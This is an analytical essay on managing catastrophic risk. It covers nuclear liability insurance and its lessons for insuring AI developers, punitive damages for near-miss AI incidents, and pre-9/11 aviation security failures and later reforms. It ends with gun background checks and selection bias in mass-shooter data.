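### Nuclear power: insurance alongside inspection

Nuclear insurers deal with the company that runs the reactor, which gives them a better chance of preventing a disaster. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would offer only about $60 million of liability cover per reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost. The Act promised government money above that amount and capped the total liability.

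Plant owners have since taken over most of the government's share. Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, provided by a pool of insurers. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so an accident on that scale would far exceed what the two layers cover.

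The shared contribution gives each owner a financial reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. The industry's mutual property insurer requires membership in the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums.

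*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers considerable credit for a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants. It is hard to say how much of this improvement would have happened without them, because the federal government also licenses every reactor, stations inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. The government tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, at about the same time as the industry began its own inspections. Apart from liability, owners also had a strong incentive to prevent accidents, because the one at Three Mile Island destroyed a new reactor and left a clean-up bill of about $1 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the accident.

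Trout also argues that insurers can price disasters with very little data. In the 1970s, they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study estimated one per 20,000. After Three Mile Island, the insurers' estimate looked much closer to the truth. But American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 combined years without another meltdown. At a rate of one per 400 years, about ten would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers' estimate was too high, and one accident is not enough to tell which.

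Nuclear insurers also had little opportunity to leave the market, since the law requires plants to carry the cover and limits what insurers can lose. They deal mainly with accidents, whereas an attacker can study what inspectors check and look for something they missed.

### When a firm is too poor to be deterred

A liability cap is a legal limit on what a company can lose, but a company also can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this second limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with assets *A* could cause harm *h*, and that spending *x* on safety reduces the probability of harm to *p*(*x*). The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If *h* is larger than *A*, the firm can lose only *A* even if it is liable for all the harm, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and spends too little on safety.

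A firm worth $10 billion might sell a product that has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure that halved this chance would save society $500 million a year on average, but would save the firm only $5 million. If the measure cost $50 million a year, a firm that cared only about money would refuse to pay for it. Doubling the damages wouldn't change that decision, because the firm couldn't pay even the original amount.

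Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this, because the firm has little reason to buy cover for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. The government could make insurance compulsory. In later work, Shavell found that this can restore the incentive for safety if insurers can observe how careful the firm is and adjust the premium. If they can't, compulsory insurance may weaken the incentive further, since the firm no longer risks even its own assets. Insurers would also have to be willing to cover $1 trillion, and the terrorism programme is capped at $100 billion even with the government's help.

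### Insurance for AI companies

Insurers have started to treat some AI risks as they treated terrorism after 2001, although AI has not yet caused a comparable loss. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, starting in January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

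Other companies see a business opportunity in insuring AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Trout lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Testudo and Vouch as competitors. These products mostly suit businesses that use AI and worry about errors such as a chatbot giving customers false information. Tran considers such losses relatively insurable because it is easy to identify the victims and measure the harm. Cover for AI developers is harder to find. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face, which concern far smaller harms than an AI-assisted biological attack.

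The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance will make AI much safer. They argued in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage companies to reduce AI safety risks. Trout wrote his article in reply. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI risks, so his employer would benefit if policymakers accepted his case. He discloses this and adds that he finished the underlying research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

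Trout concedes that cyber insurers struggled for years to price a fast-changing risk, and that some supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced liability but made the next attack harder to prevent. But he thinks the sceptics overlook how poor AI companies' incentives already are. The companies are racing one another, their safety research also benefits competitors, and they could not pay for a large enough disaster. An insurer with its own money at stake might therefore improve matters, even if insurance makes its customers somewhat less careful. Premiums based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models would at least make riskier expansion more expensive.

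Trout also argues that data on AI are easier to obtain than data on early nuclear plants, because insurers can test a live model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave. This is a good point about some risks, but such tests provide only part of what insurers need to know about catastrophic misuse. Testers may find that a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, but they can't find out how many people will seek that help or how many could use it successfully. Trout expects AI risk to involve fewer adaptive adversaries than cyber risk, but that assumption does not hold for deliberate attacks.

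Trout's proposals would change the market considerably. He favours liability without proof of negligence for certain catastrophes, and a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, which would inspect its members and charge them according to risk. If they won't form one, the government could require cover and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly. Both arrangements have precedents in nuclear power. Trout accepts that, without intervention, insurers would respond to a catastrophic AI risk by adding exclusions, so his disagreement with the sceptics is narrower than it first appears.

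Nuclear insurance offers no quick solution for AI. Its inspections and ratings took decades to develop, for a few dozen companies running similar machines on known sites. A mutual insurer for AI developers would also cover only its members, and an attacker can use a model whose developer never joined.

### Punitive damages for incidents a company can survive

A firm cannot pay damages greater than its assets, which limits how far liability can deter it from risking a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should get around this limit by awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then still have the money to pay for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

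Suppose a company's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million incident, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the incident and $100 million from the disaster. A court could not collect $10 trillion, but it could add $10 billion of punitive damages to the $100 million in compensation for the smaller incident. A 1 per cent chance of paying $10.1 billion costs the company $101 million a year on average, which matches the total expected harm.

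American law makes this difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 100 times the compensation. Many companies couldn't pay $10 billion, so Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

A deeper objection is that companies may suppress small incidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose the company installs a filter that stops clumsy users but not skilled ones. The chance of a small incident falls to 0.5 per cent. The company's expected bill then falls from $101 million to $50.5 million, but the expected harm falls only from $101 million to $100.5 million. Weil recognises this danger, and would make the size of the award depend on how far the precautions that prevent the small harm would also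 reduce the large one. This correction is right in principle, but a court would have to estimate that reduction for a disaster that had never happened. The proposal also does little about threats that produce few small incidents beforehand.

### Estimating disasters that have never happened

Courts, insurers and regulators need some estimate of the risk of a very large loss. As with the earthquake, a few decades of records will probably contain no example of one, so anyone relying on those records alone would put the cost at zero.

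*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for better estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the exercise regularly so that they overlook fewer possible disasters. Keeping the two groups separate matters because people who have written a vivid story may come to find it too plausible. The procedure could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

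Their model is the terrorism programme, which makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The 2026 exercise combined a physical and a cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Insurers projected about $1.6 billion in losses from property damage and workers' injuries, and about $12.9 billion in cyber losses, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The exercise could have shown an insurer concerned mainly with damaged buildings that its cyber losses might be much larger.

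But the Treasury specifies the attack scenario and asks insurers only what it would cost. They don't have to estimate how likely it is, so the programme is a precedent for only half of what Carpenter and colleagues want. Likelihood is harder to estimate for deliberate attacks than for accidents, because it depends on what attackers want, what they can do and how they respond to defences.

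## Aviation security before September 2001: a system built for the attacks it knew

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organisation, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The hijackers got past a security system that had operated for three decades and had a good record against the kinds of attack officials had studied.

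### How earlier attacks shaped the system

Hijackers made 137 attempts in the United States between 1968 and 1972, or about 27 a year. Most of those in the late 1960s wanted to go to Cuba, and some later ones demanded ransoms. After two very violent hijackings in 1972, the government ordered airlines to screen every passenger and cabin bag from January 1973, and attempts fell to one or two that year. Jane Garvey ran the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set the security rules, from 1997 to 2002. In *Statement of Jane Garvey to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (Garvey, 2003), she acknowledged later waves of hijacking but said that the domestic total never returned to its peak. By September 2001 the country had gone more than ten years without a domestic hijacking, while other countries had seen nearly 200.

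Screening probably deserves much of the credit, but not all. In February 1973 Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which made it a much less attractive destination. The economist William Landes (1978) estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings between 1973 and 1976 if there had been no screening and the chance of catching a hijacker had stayed at its 1972 level. He estimated that screening cost $3 million to $9 million for each hijacking it prevented.

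Bombs then became the main worry. In December 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The suitcase had started its journey in Malta, and its owner was not on the plane. One defence is *bag matching*, in which the airline refuses to carry a suitcase unless its owner has boarded, which works against a bomber who wants to live. In 1995 police in Manila uncovered a plot to bomb as many as 12 American airliners over the Pacific with devices that the attackers would leave behind. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, investigators at first suspected another bomb, although they later blamed a fuel tank. A presidential commission set up after the crash also concentrated on explosives.

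Most features of the system had developed in response to particular incidents, according to *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement from January 2004. An incident in 1987 could have taught officials that some attackers were willing to die. A man whom an airline had recently fired used his staff pass to avoid screening, killed his former supervisor on board PSA Flight 1771 and brought the plane down, killing everyone else. The authorities tightened control of staff passes, but they still based bag matching and crew training on the assumption that attackers wanted to survive.

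### Watch lists and passenger selection

Intelligence was the first layer of defence. The FAA's no-fly list contained 12 names, while a State Department watch list called TIPOFF contained about 60,000. In late August 2001 officials added two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, to TIPOFF, but nobody gave their names to the FAA. Intelligence agencies were reluctant to share secret information with airlines, and the FAA made little effort to get it. *Adaptation*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's final report, records that the FAA's longtime security chief first heard of TIPOFF at a commission hearing in January 2004.

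That official was Cathal Flynn, who held the job from 1993 to 2000. In *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (2004), he argued that airlines could have disrupted the attacks, and perhaps defeated them, by refusing to carry people on the government's lists and reporting their reservations to the police. He seems right, at least about the two men whose names the government had.

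The next layer was the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which airlines introduced in the late 1990s. It scored each passenger against a profile, using information such as how they had bought their ticket, and selected some people at random. Ticket agents could select others, for example passengers who lacked proper identification.

| Flight | Hijackers | Selected | What happened to their checked bags |
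|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4 | Staff scanned two men's bags and held one man's until he boarded; the fourth man had none |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | No extra checks |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 | Staff held two men's bags until they boarded; three men had none |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | Staff scanned his bag for explosives |
| Total | 19 | 10 | |

The hearing statement in January 2004 listed only nine selectees. It left out Mohamed Atta, the leader of the plot, whom CAPPS had selected that morning in Portland, Maine, before his connecting flight to Boston. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* to its final report give the number as ten and add that the choice of Atta was apparently random. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) uses the phrase "more than half", which fits ten of the 19 hijackers. A ticket agent at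 Dulles airport, near Washington, had picked two of the ten because one lacked photo identification and both seemed suspicious. Without those two and Atta, the profile itself seems to have picked seven.

Selecting seven of the 19 hijackers was still impressive, since CAPPS selected at most 7 per cent of passengers and would have picked only one or two of 19 ordinary travellers. But selection had no effect on what happened at the checkpoint. Before airlines computerised the system, staff had also searched selectees' cabin bags. The FAA dropped this requirement because it worried about discrimination and delays, and because officials thought the checkpoints were working. The remaining consequences of selection did not matter to the hijackers, because they carried their weapons in the cabin.

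Flynn's defence of this arrangement has merit. In mid-2000 there were only 101 machines for detecting explosives in checked luggage, at 37 airports, so the airlines needed a way to choose whose luggage to scan. Everyone already went through the checkpoint, so there was no need to choose whom to screen there.

Selection was also weak evidence against any particular person. Airlines carried about 1.8 million passengers a day, so CAPPS could select up to 126,000 of them. If ten selectees were hijackers, the chance that any given selectee was one would still be less than 1 in 10,000. Airports could not have treated all selectees as terrorists, but staff could have searched their cabin bags. At five minutes each, the searches would have taken about 10,500 hours of work a day across the country, which is expensive but feasible. CAPPS had selected many of the hijackers, but the authorities had limited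 the response to measures that would stop a bomber who did not board the plane.

### The checkpoint and the rules on knives

Each hijacker then had to walk through a metal detector, which staff had set to detect about as much metal as a small handgun contains. The rules banned guns and long knives but allowed blades shorter than four inches. In 1993, the FAA had considered banning all knives but rejected the idea because small blades were hard to detect, and more sensitive detectors would have caused many more false alarms and longer queues.

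Only Dulles, where the hijackers of Flight 77 boarded, had cameras at the relevant checkpoint. Three of the five men set off the first metal detector, and two of them also set off the second. A screener passed a hand-held detector over both and let them through without finding out what caused the alarms. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of its final report, quotes an expert who watched the recording and judged the screening "marginal at best".

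Better screening might not have stopped the hijackers. Under the rules, a screener who found a short knife would have had to give it back. A careful search could have turned up the Mace or pepper spray that hijackers apparently used on at least two flights, which passengers needed an airline's permission to carry. It could also have found box cutters, which the airlines' guide did not allow in the cabin, although it included no instructions for telling one from a permitted pocket knife. The 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, another hearing statement, suggests, probably correctly, that closer screening of selectees would have given the system a better chance.

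The checkpoint seems to have done what officials most wanted from it. Flynn thought the hijackers probably avoided guns because they feared screeners would find them. In 2000, staff at the main checkpoint for Flight 11's gate in Boston reported confiscating 13 guns and no knives.

The long absence of hijackings persuaded officials that the checkpoints were better than they were. Government inspectors had found serious weaknesses for 20 years, and screeners often missed obvious test items. Weak checkpoints could still deter an amateur who wanted to go to Cuba and feared prison. A decade without hijackings was therefore little evidence of how they would perform against a trained team that had studied the rules and taken practice flights.

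### Why crews cooperated

Little else could stop the hijackers once they had boarded. The FAA employed 33 air marshals, almost all on international routes, and an attacker could force a cockpit door. Crews had learned the Common Strategy, which was to play for time, land as soon as possible and accommodate hijackers rather than fight them. Experience with scores of hijackings supported it. Most hijackers wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

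A rough calculation shows why this advice was sensible and how badly it could fail. Suppose 100 people are on board. If the hijackers want to bargain, cooperation leads to one death on average, while fighting leads to ten because the hijackers may have guns or a bomb. If they plan to crash into a crowded building, cooperation leads to 1,100 deaths, including 1,000 on the ground, and fighting leads to 100. Let *q* be the probability that they plan to crash. The expected number of deaths is then (1 − *q*) + 1,100*q* with cooperation and 10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* with fighting. Cooperation leads to fewer expected deaths as long as *q* is below 9/1,009, or about 0.9 per cent.

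Almost anyone relying on the historical record would have chosen to cooperate. But even a long record could not show that *q* was low enough to justify cooperating. If one hijacking in 100 were a suicide attack, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 hijackings. Even a small *q* matters a great deal because a suicide attack can also kill people on the ground, and ordinary hijackings provided no experience of that kind of loss.

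The hijackers made their plan look like the familiar kind of hijacking. On three of the flights they claimed to have a bomb, and on Flights 11 and 93 they announced that the plane was returning to the airport. At first, crews had no reason to depart from their training.

### What the passengers on Flight 93 learned

United Flight 93 took off from Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. Planes hit the World Trade Center towers at 8:46 and 9:03, and the hijackers on Flight 93 did not attack until 9:28. They forced the passengers to the back but let them use their phones. At least ten passengers and two crew members spoke to people on the ground, and in at least five calls they shared news of the World Trade Center attacks.

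One caller said that the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers attacked at 9:57, 29 minutes after the takeover. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the plane to throw them off their feet, then flew it into the ground when they seemed close to breaking into the cockpit. All 40 passengers and crew died. The plane was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where its target was the Capitol or the White House.

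The passengers changed their response faster than the aviation authorities did. At 9:19, United dispatcher Ed Ballinger began, on his own initiative, to warn his flights about cockpit intrusions. His message reached Flight 93 at 9:24, and two minutes before the hijackers attacked, the captain asked him to confirm it. The commission found no evidence that American Airlines sent any cockpit warnings that day.

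The passengers on Flight 93 are a rare case of people learning from a catastrophic attack quickly enough to limit it. They could only because three other planes had already been hijacked, their own had left late and their phones worked. The four flights were scheduled to depart within 25 minutes of one another. If Flight 93 had left on time and been hijacked as early in the flight as the others, its passengers might have had no news to act on.

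### The warnings that existed

People had attempted similar attacks before. In 1974 Samuel Byck shot his way on to an airliner in Baltimore, intending to crash it into the White House, but it never left the gate. In 1994 Algerian terrorists hijacked an Air France plane and apparently planned to crash it in Paris, but French police stormed it on the ground. A member of the Manila group later told investigators that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

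FAA analysts also wrote in 1998 and 1999 that al-Qaeda might fly a hijacked airliner into an American landmark, though they thought this unlikely. In the spring of 2001 the agency told airports that hijackers who wanted a spectacular suicide would probably prefer a domestic flight, as UPI's *New Sept. 11 report shows U.S. blunders* (2005) recounts. But in its presentation to airlines and airports, the agency also said that no group appeared to be considering such a hijacking.

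These warnings arrived among many other reports. The FAA's intelligence unit received nearly 200 reports a day, or about 32,000 between April and 10 September 2001. In that period it produced 105 daily summaries for the agency's leaders. Fifty-two mentioned bin Laden or al-Qaeda. Of those, five mentioned hijacking and two mentioned suicide attacks, neither in connection with aviation. The president's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September, according to the 9/11 Commission. Much of the reporting pointed to attacks overseas.

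In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but the FAA learned of the memo only after the attacks. The FAA did know that the authorities had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui in August after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school. Its analysts might have taken that arrest more seriously if they had also seen the memo.

An FAA spokeswoman told the New York Times in 2005 that the agency had plenty of information about threats but nothing specific enough to tailor a defence to. This is a fairly persuasive explanation of why the FAA didn't foresee the plot, but a weaker excuse for its lack of precautions. The agency's leaders usually waited for specific and credible evidence before tightening security, although they knew how rare such evidence was. Searching selectees' cabin bags also made sense even if nobody foresaw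 a suicide attack, because ordinary hijackers can use knives too. The FAA itself had listed short knives as a vulnerability in 1994.

### Whether the reforms work against new attacks

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The same law put federal employees in charge of checkpoints and required explosives screening for all checked bags, more air marshals and stronger cockpit doors. Minutes from the FAA (2002) describe a review of more than 1,300 suggestions from the public and industry. That review also recommended strengthening the doors.

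Some of these measures protect against more kinds of attack than the ones they replaced. Scanning a suitcase can reveal a bomb even if its owner is willing to die. A strong door keeps out a hijacker with a knife, a box cutter or an improvised weapon nobody has thought of yet, as long as the pilots refuse to open it. Before the attacks, they probably would have opened it. In early 2001 the head of the pilots' union security committee said he would open even a vault door to save a flight attendant with a noose around her neck.

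The doors have also enabled a different kind of attack. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain, who was the person most able to save the plane, could not get through a door designed to keep out dangerous passengers.

Checkpoint rules have followed past attacks more closely:

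- In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami. American screeners later made passengers take off their shoes, a rule that lasted until 2025.
- In August 2006 British police arrested men who planned to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives in drinks bottles. Governments first banned liquids from the cabin and then limited the size of containers.
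- On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. The TSA then sped up its introduction of body scanners.

In each case the attackers chose a weapon that screeners were not looking for. The watch lists were still unreliable too. Abdulmutallab's father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about his son, and officials had put the son's name in a large database but not on the no-fly list. The British police, by contrast, had been watching the liquid-bomb plotters for months, and surveillance of that kind could work whatever weapon the plotters chose.

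The checkpoints may still have helped. Reid could not light his fuse, and Abdulmutallab's device burned him without exploding properly. Bombers who have to get past metal detectors and X-ray machines need small, unusual devices, which are probably less reliable. But the two failures also involved luck, and nobody knows how many potential attackers the checkpoints deterred.

Covert tests of airport screeners have had discouraging results. The Congressional Research Service cites an early audit in which both federal and private screeners performed poorly. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests. These investigators knew the system's weaknesses, so an ordinary attacker would presumably succeed less often. However, the September 2001 hijackers had also studied the system.

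The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller (2008) compared the cost per life saved of two of the reforms. They assumed that attacks on the scale of September 2001 would otherwise kill about 300 people a year on average. They credited the cockpit doors, which cost $40 million a year, with preventing about 17 per cent of those deaths, or 50 a year, at about $800,000 per life saved. They credited air marshals, who cost $900 million a year, with preventing fewer than 2 per cent, or about five deaths a year, at $180 million per life saved. The percentages were judgements rather than measurements, but to be as cost-effective as the doors, the marshals would have to prevent more than 1,000 deaths a year, which is more than the 300 that the attacks were assumed to cause.

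Nobody has taken over an American passenger flight since 2001. This is encouraging, but officials took too much comfort from a similar record before the attacks, and passengers may deserve some of the credit. Passengers and crew overpowered both Reid and Abdulmutallab. Since Flight 93, people have expected one another to resist. This norm costs almost nothing and works against shoe bombs as well as knives, but not against a bomb in the hold or a rogue pilot behind a locked cockpit door.

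## Gun background checks and mass shooters who bought their weapons legally

The September 2001 hijackers could take short knives through a checkpoint because the rules allowed short knives. Similarly, many American mass shooters bought their guns legally, often after passing a records check. These purchases show which attackers a records check is likely to miss, but they don't prove that background checks fail, as critics of the checks sometimes claim.

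### How a background check works

Anyone in the business of selling guns in the United States needs a federal licence and must run a background check before handing over a gun. The buyer shows identification and signs a form declaring, among other things, that he has not been convicted of a felony (broadly, a crime that carries more than a year in prison). The dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI or, in some states, to a state agency. Staff there search the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, a group of databases of criminal, court and other records. They usually reply within minutes to approve, refuse or delay the sale.

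Federal law bars several groups from buying guns, among others people with a felony conviction or indictment, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people involuntarily committed to a mental institution, people convicted of domestic violence or under certain restraining orders for it, and people in the country illegally. States can add other grounds. But many warning signs don't disqualify a buyer, including most minor convictions and a voluntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Someone whose first serious crime will be a massacre has no disqualifying record for a background check to find.

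If the FBI hasn't finished a background check within three business days, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale. Since 2022, the wait can last up to ten business days for a buyer under 21 whose juvenile record needs further investigation. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run checks, though about 20 states require them for at least some private sales. In a 2015 survey by Matthew Miller and colleagues, 22 per cent of people who had recently acquired a gun said they had done so without a check.

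*Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authorities received about 22.4 million applications to buy guns or obtain permits in 2021 and refused about 371,000, or 1.7 per cent. A felony conviction, charge or arrest accounted for 46 per cent of the refusals with a recorded reason, and mental health records for 7 per cent. Most people the FBI refuses face no investigation. It refused about 154,000 applications that year, and federal agents in field offices investigated 15,000 of them.

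### How mass shooters obtained their guns

Critics usually cite a figure from the Violence Project, a federally funded database compiled by Jillian Peterson and James Densley. The database covers 172 people who committed public mass shootings (attacks in which at least four victims died) between 1966 and 2019. The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) reports that 77 per cent of them bought at least some of their guns legally and 13 per cent bought guns illegally.

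These percentages cover only the cases in which the researchers could establish how the shooter got his guns. They could not do so in 32.5 per cent of cases, which leaves about 116 of the 172 shooters. Roughly 89 of them bought a gun legally and 15 bought one illegally. About 22, or 19 per cent, took guns from someone else, according to Kane, Lopez and Haskins (2023), in *Public Mass Shootings Research*. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some shooters obtained guns in more than one way. The overview by Kane and colleagues applies the 77 per cent to shootings outside schools, but their more detailed passage agrees with the 2022 article. The share of all 172 shooters who bought a gun legally would be 52 per cent if none of the 56 whose source of guns is unconfirmed did so, and 84 per cent if all of them did.

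Some of these purchases also took place before 1994, when federal law first required background checks. Until then, a buyer generally only had to sign a form.

By contrast, more than 80 per cent of those who attacked primary and secondary schools stole guns from family members, mostly because they were too young to buy their own. That figure comes from only about a dozen attackers, but it is plausible. When a teenager takes a relative's gun, prevention depends on how the relative stored it.

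Peterson and Densley (2026), in *Trends and Recommendations*, extend the database to the end of 2025, covering 198 shootings, 202 shooters and 1,410 deaths. They still find that many shooters obtain guns legally. The Violence Prevention Project's *Research Summary* puts the share at 64 per cent but doesn't specify whether the total includes unconfirmed cases, so the drop from 77 per cent may reflect a different way of counting.

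Many shooters who bought guns legally had a criminal record. In the data to 2019, 64.5 per cent of shooters had one. If the same was true of the 116 whose purchases the researchers traced, at least 41 per cent of them had a criminal record and bought a gun legally. Presumably most of these shooters had committed offences that didn't disqualify them from buying a gun, or had bought the gun before committing them.

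### Buffalo, and the records that officials missed

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, who was 18, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The year before, he had answered a school question about his future plans by writing that he wanted to commit a murder-suicide. State police took him to a hospital for a psychiatric evaluation. He said he had been joking, and the hospital released him. The evaluation didn't bar him from buying a gun because it wasn't a commitment to an institution, and nobody asked a court for a red-flag order, which would have barred him temporarily. He then passed a background check and bought a semi-automatic rifle from a shop in upstate New York.

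Gendron had no disqualifying record, so the staff who ran the check made no mistake. At the time, New York required a licence for a handgun but not for a rifle. Weeks after the attack, the state began requiring a licence to buy a semi-automatic rifle and raised the minimum age to 21. A licensing officer who asked the police about Gendron might have learned about the school threat, though it is hard to know whether the officer would have refused him.

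In other cases the attacker did have a disqualifying record. Devin Kelley, who killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017 (the official count includes an unborn child), passed checks because the Air Force had never reported his conviction for domestic assault. Dylann Roof had admitted possessing drugs before he tried to buy a pistol in 2015, but an FBI examiner couldn't find the police report, partly because of a clerical error about which department had arrested him. After three business days without a decision, the dealer sold Roof the pistol, and he killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

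Seth Ator's case is of a third kind. A dealer refused to sell him a gun in 2014 after he failed a background check, and he later bought a rifle from a private seller who did not run one. He killed seven people in and around Midland and Odessa, Texas, in 2019.

Better record-keeping could have stopped the sales to Kelley and Roof, and a check on private sales might have stopped Ator. Neither would have made a difference in Buffalo. Statistics on "legal" purchases can blur this distinction, because a disqualified buyer who passes a check still breaks the law, even though the sale looks legal to the shop.

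### Why the 77 per cent figure doesn't show that checks fail

The Violence Project counts only people who attacked, so it leaves out those who wanted to commit a massacre but gave up after being refused a gun, and those who never tried to buy one because they expected to be refused.

Suppose that two countries each have 100 mass shooters, 77 of whom bought their guns legally. Background checks have never stopped anyone in the first country, but in the second they have stopped another 100 people who would otherwise have attacked. The checks prevented none of the potential attacks in the first country and half in the second, but a database of attackers would show the same 77 per cent of legal buyers in both. In general, if *A* people attack and the checks stop *B* others, the checks have prevented *B*/(*A* + *B*) of the potential attacks, but the database gives only *A*.

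Effective checks can even raise the percentage of mass shooters who bought their guns legally. If there are 100 would-be attackers, 60 of them eligible to buy a gun, and nobody runs checks, all 100 get guns and attack, and 60 per cent of them are eligible buyers. If checks stop 30 of the 40 ineligible ones, 70 people attack, and 86 per cent of them are eligible buyers. This distortion is called *selection bias*, which occurs when the way cases enter a database affects the pattern researchers find in it.

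The 77 per cent figure is still useful for judging what better enforcement could achieve. If most known attackers were eligible buyers, complete records and checks on every sale would mainly affect the minority who weren't.

To find out whether checks work, researchers need to estimate how many attacks would have happened without them. One approach is to compare people who were refused a gun with similar people who got one. Mona Wright and colleagues (1999) did this for ordinary crime in California, comparing 170 people whom the state had refused a handgun because of a felony conviction with 2,470 buyers who had a felony arrest but no conviction. Over the next three years, the buyers were 21 per cent more likely to be arrested for a gun offence and 24 per cent more likely to be arrested for a violent one. The convicted group might be expected to be more dangerous, so the true benefit of refusal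 may be larger.

Nobody could do the same for mass shootings. Going by the Violence Project's totals, there have been about five a year since 2020, or roughly one for every 50 million adults. Even if refused applicants were 100 times as dangerous as the average adult, the 371,000 refused in 2021 would be expected to commit fewer than one mass shooting a year.

The alternative is to compare states whose laws changed with states whose laws didn't. This works reasonably well for ordinary homicide, but much less well for mass shootings. A state with 2 per cent of the population would have about one public mass shooting every ten years on average, and a 37 per cent chance of having none in a decade. If a new law halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61 per cent, so a decade without a shooting would be only weak evidence that the law had worked. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating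 Joint Effects of Gun Policies* identifies the same two difficulties: the events are rare, and there are only 50 states to compare.

### Wider checks compared with licences

A universal or comprehensive background check law extends the check to private sales. A licensing law, also called a permit-to-purchase law, requires buyers to get a permit before going to the seller. They often have to apply in person to the police, and some states also require fingerprints or safety training.

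In a 2020 study of ordinary gun homicide, Alexander McCourt and colleagues used *synthetic controls* to examine four states. For Connecticut, which introduced handgun licensing in 1995, they combined data from other states into a weighted average that had closely tracked Connecticut's homicide rate before the law, then used it to estimate the rate without the law. Connecticut's actual gun homicide rate was about 28 per cent lower than the estimate. In Missouri, which repealed its licensing law in 2007, the rate was about 47 per cent higher than estimated. Maryland and Pennsylvania had extended handgun checks to private sales without requiring a licence, and the researchers found no comparable benefit there.

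*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies that use this method, finds that the evidence for licensing is compelling and that the effects of other policies vary from place to place. One state's experience is not decisive, though.

 Violence in St Louis rose sharply from 2014, for example, for reasons that may have had little to do with the permit law.

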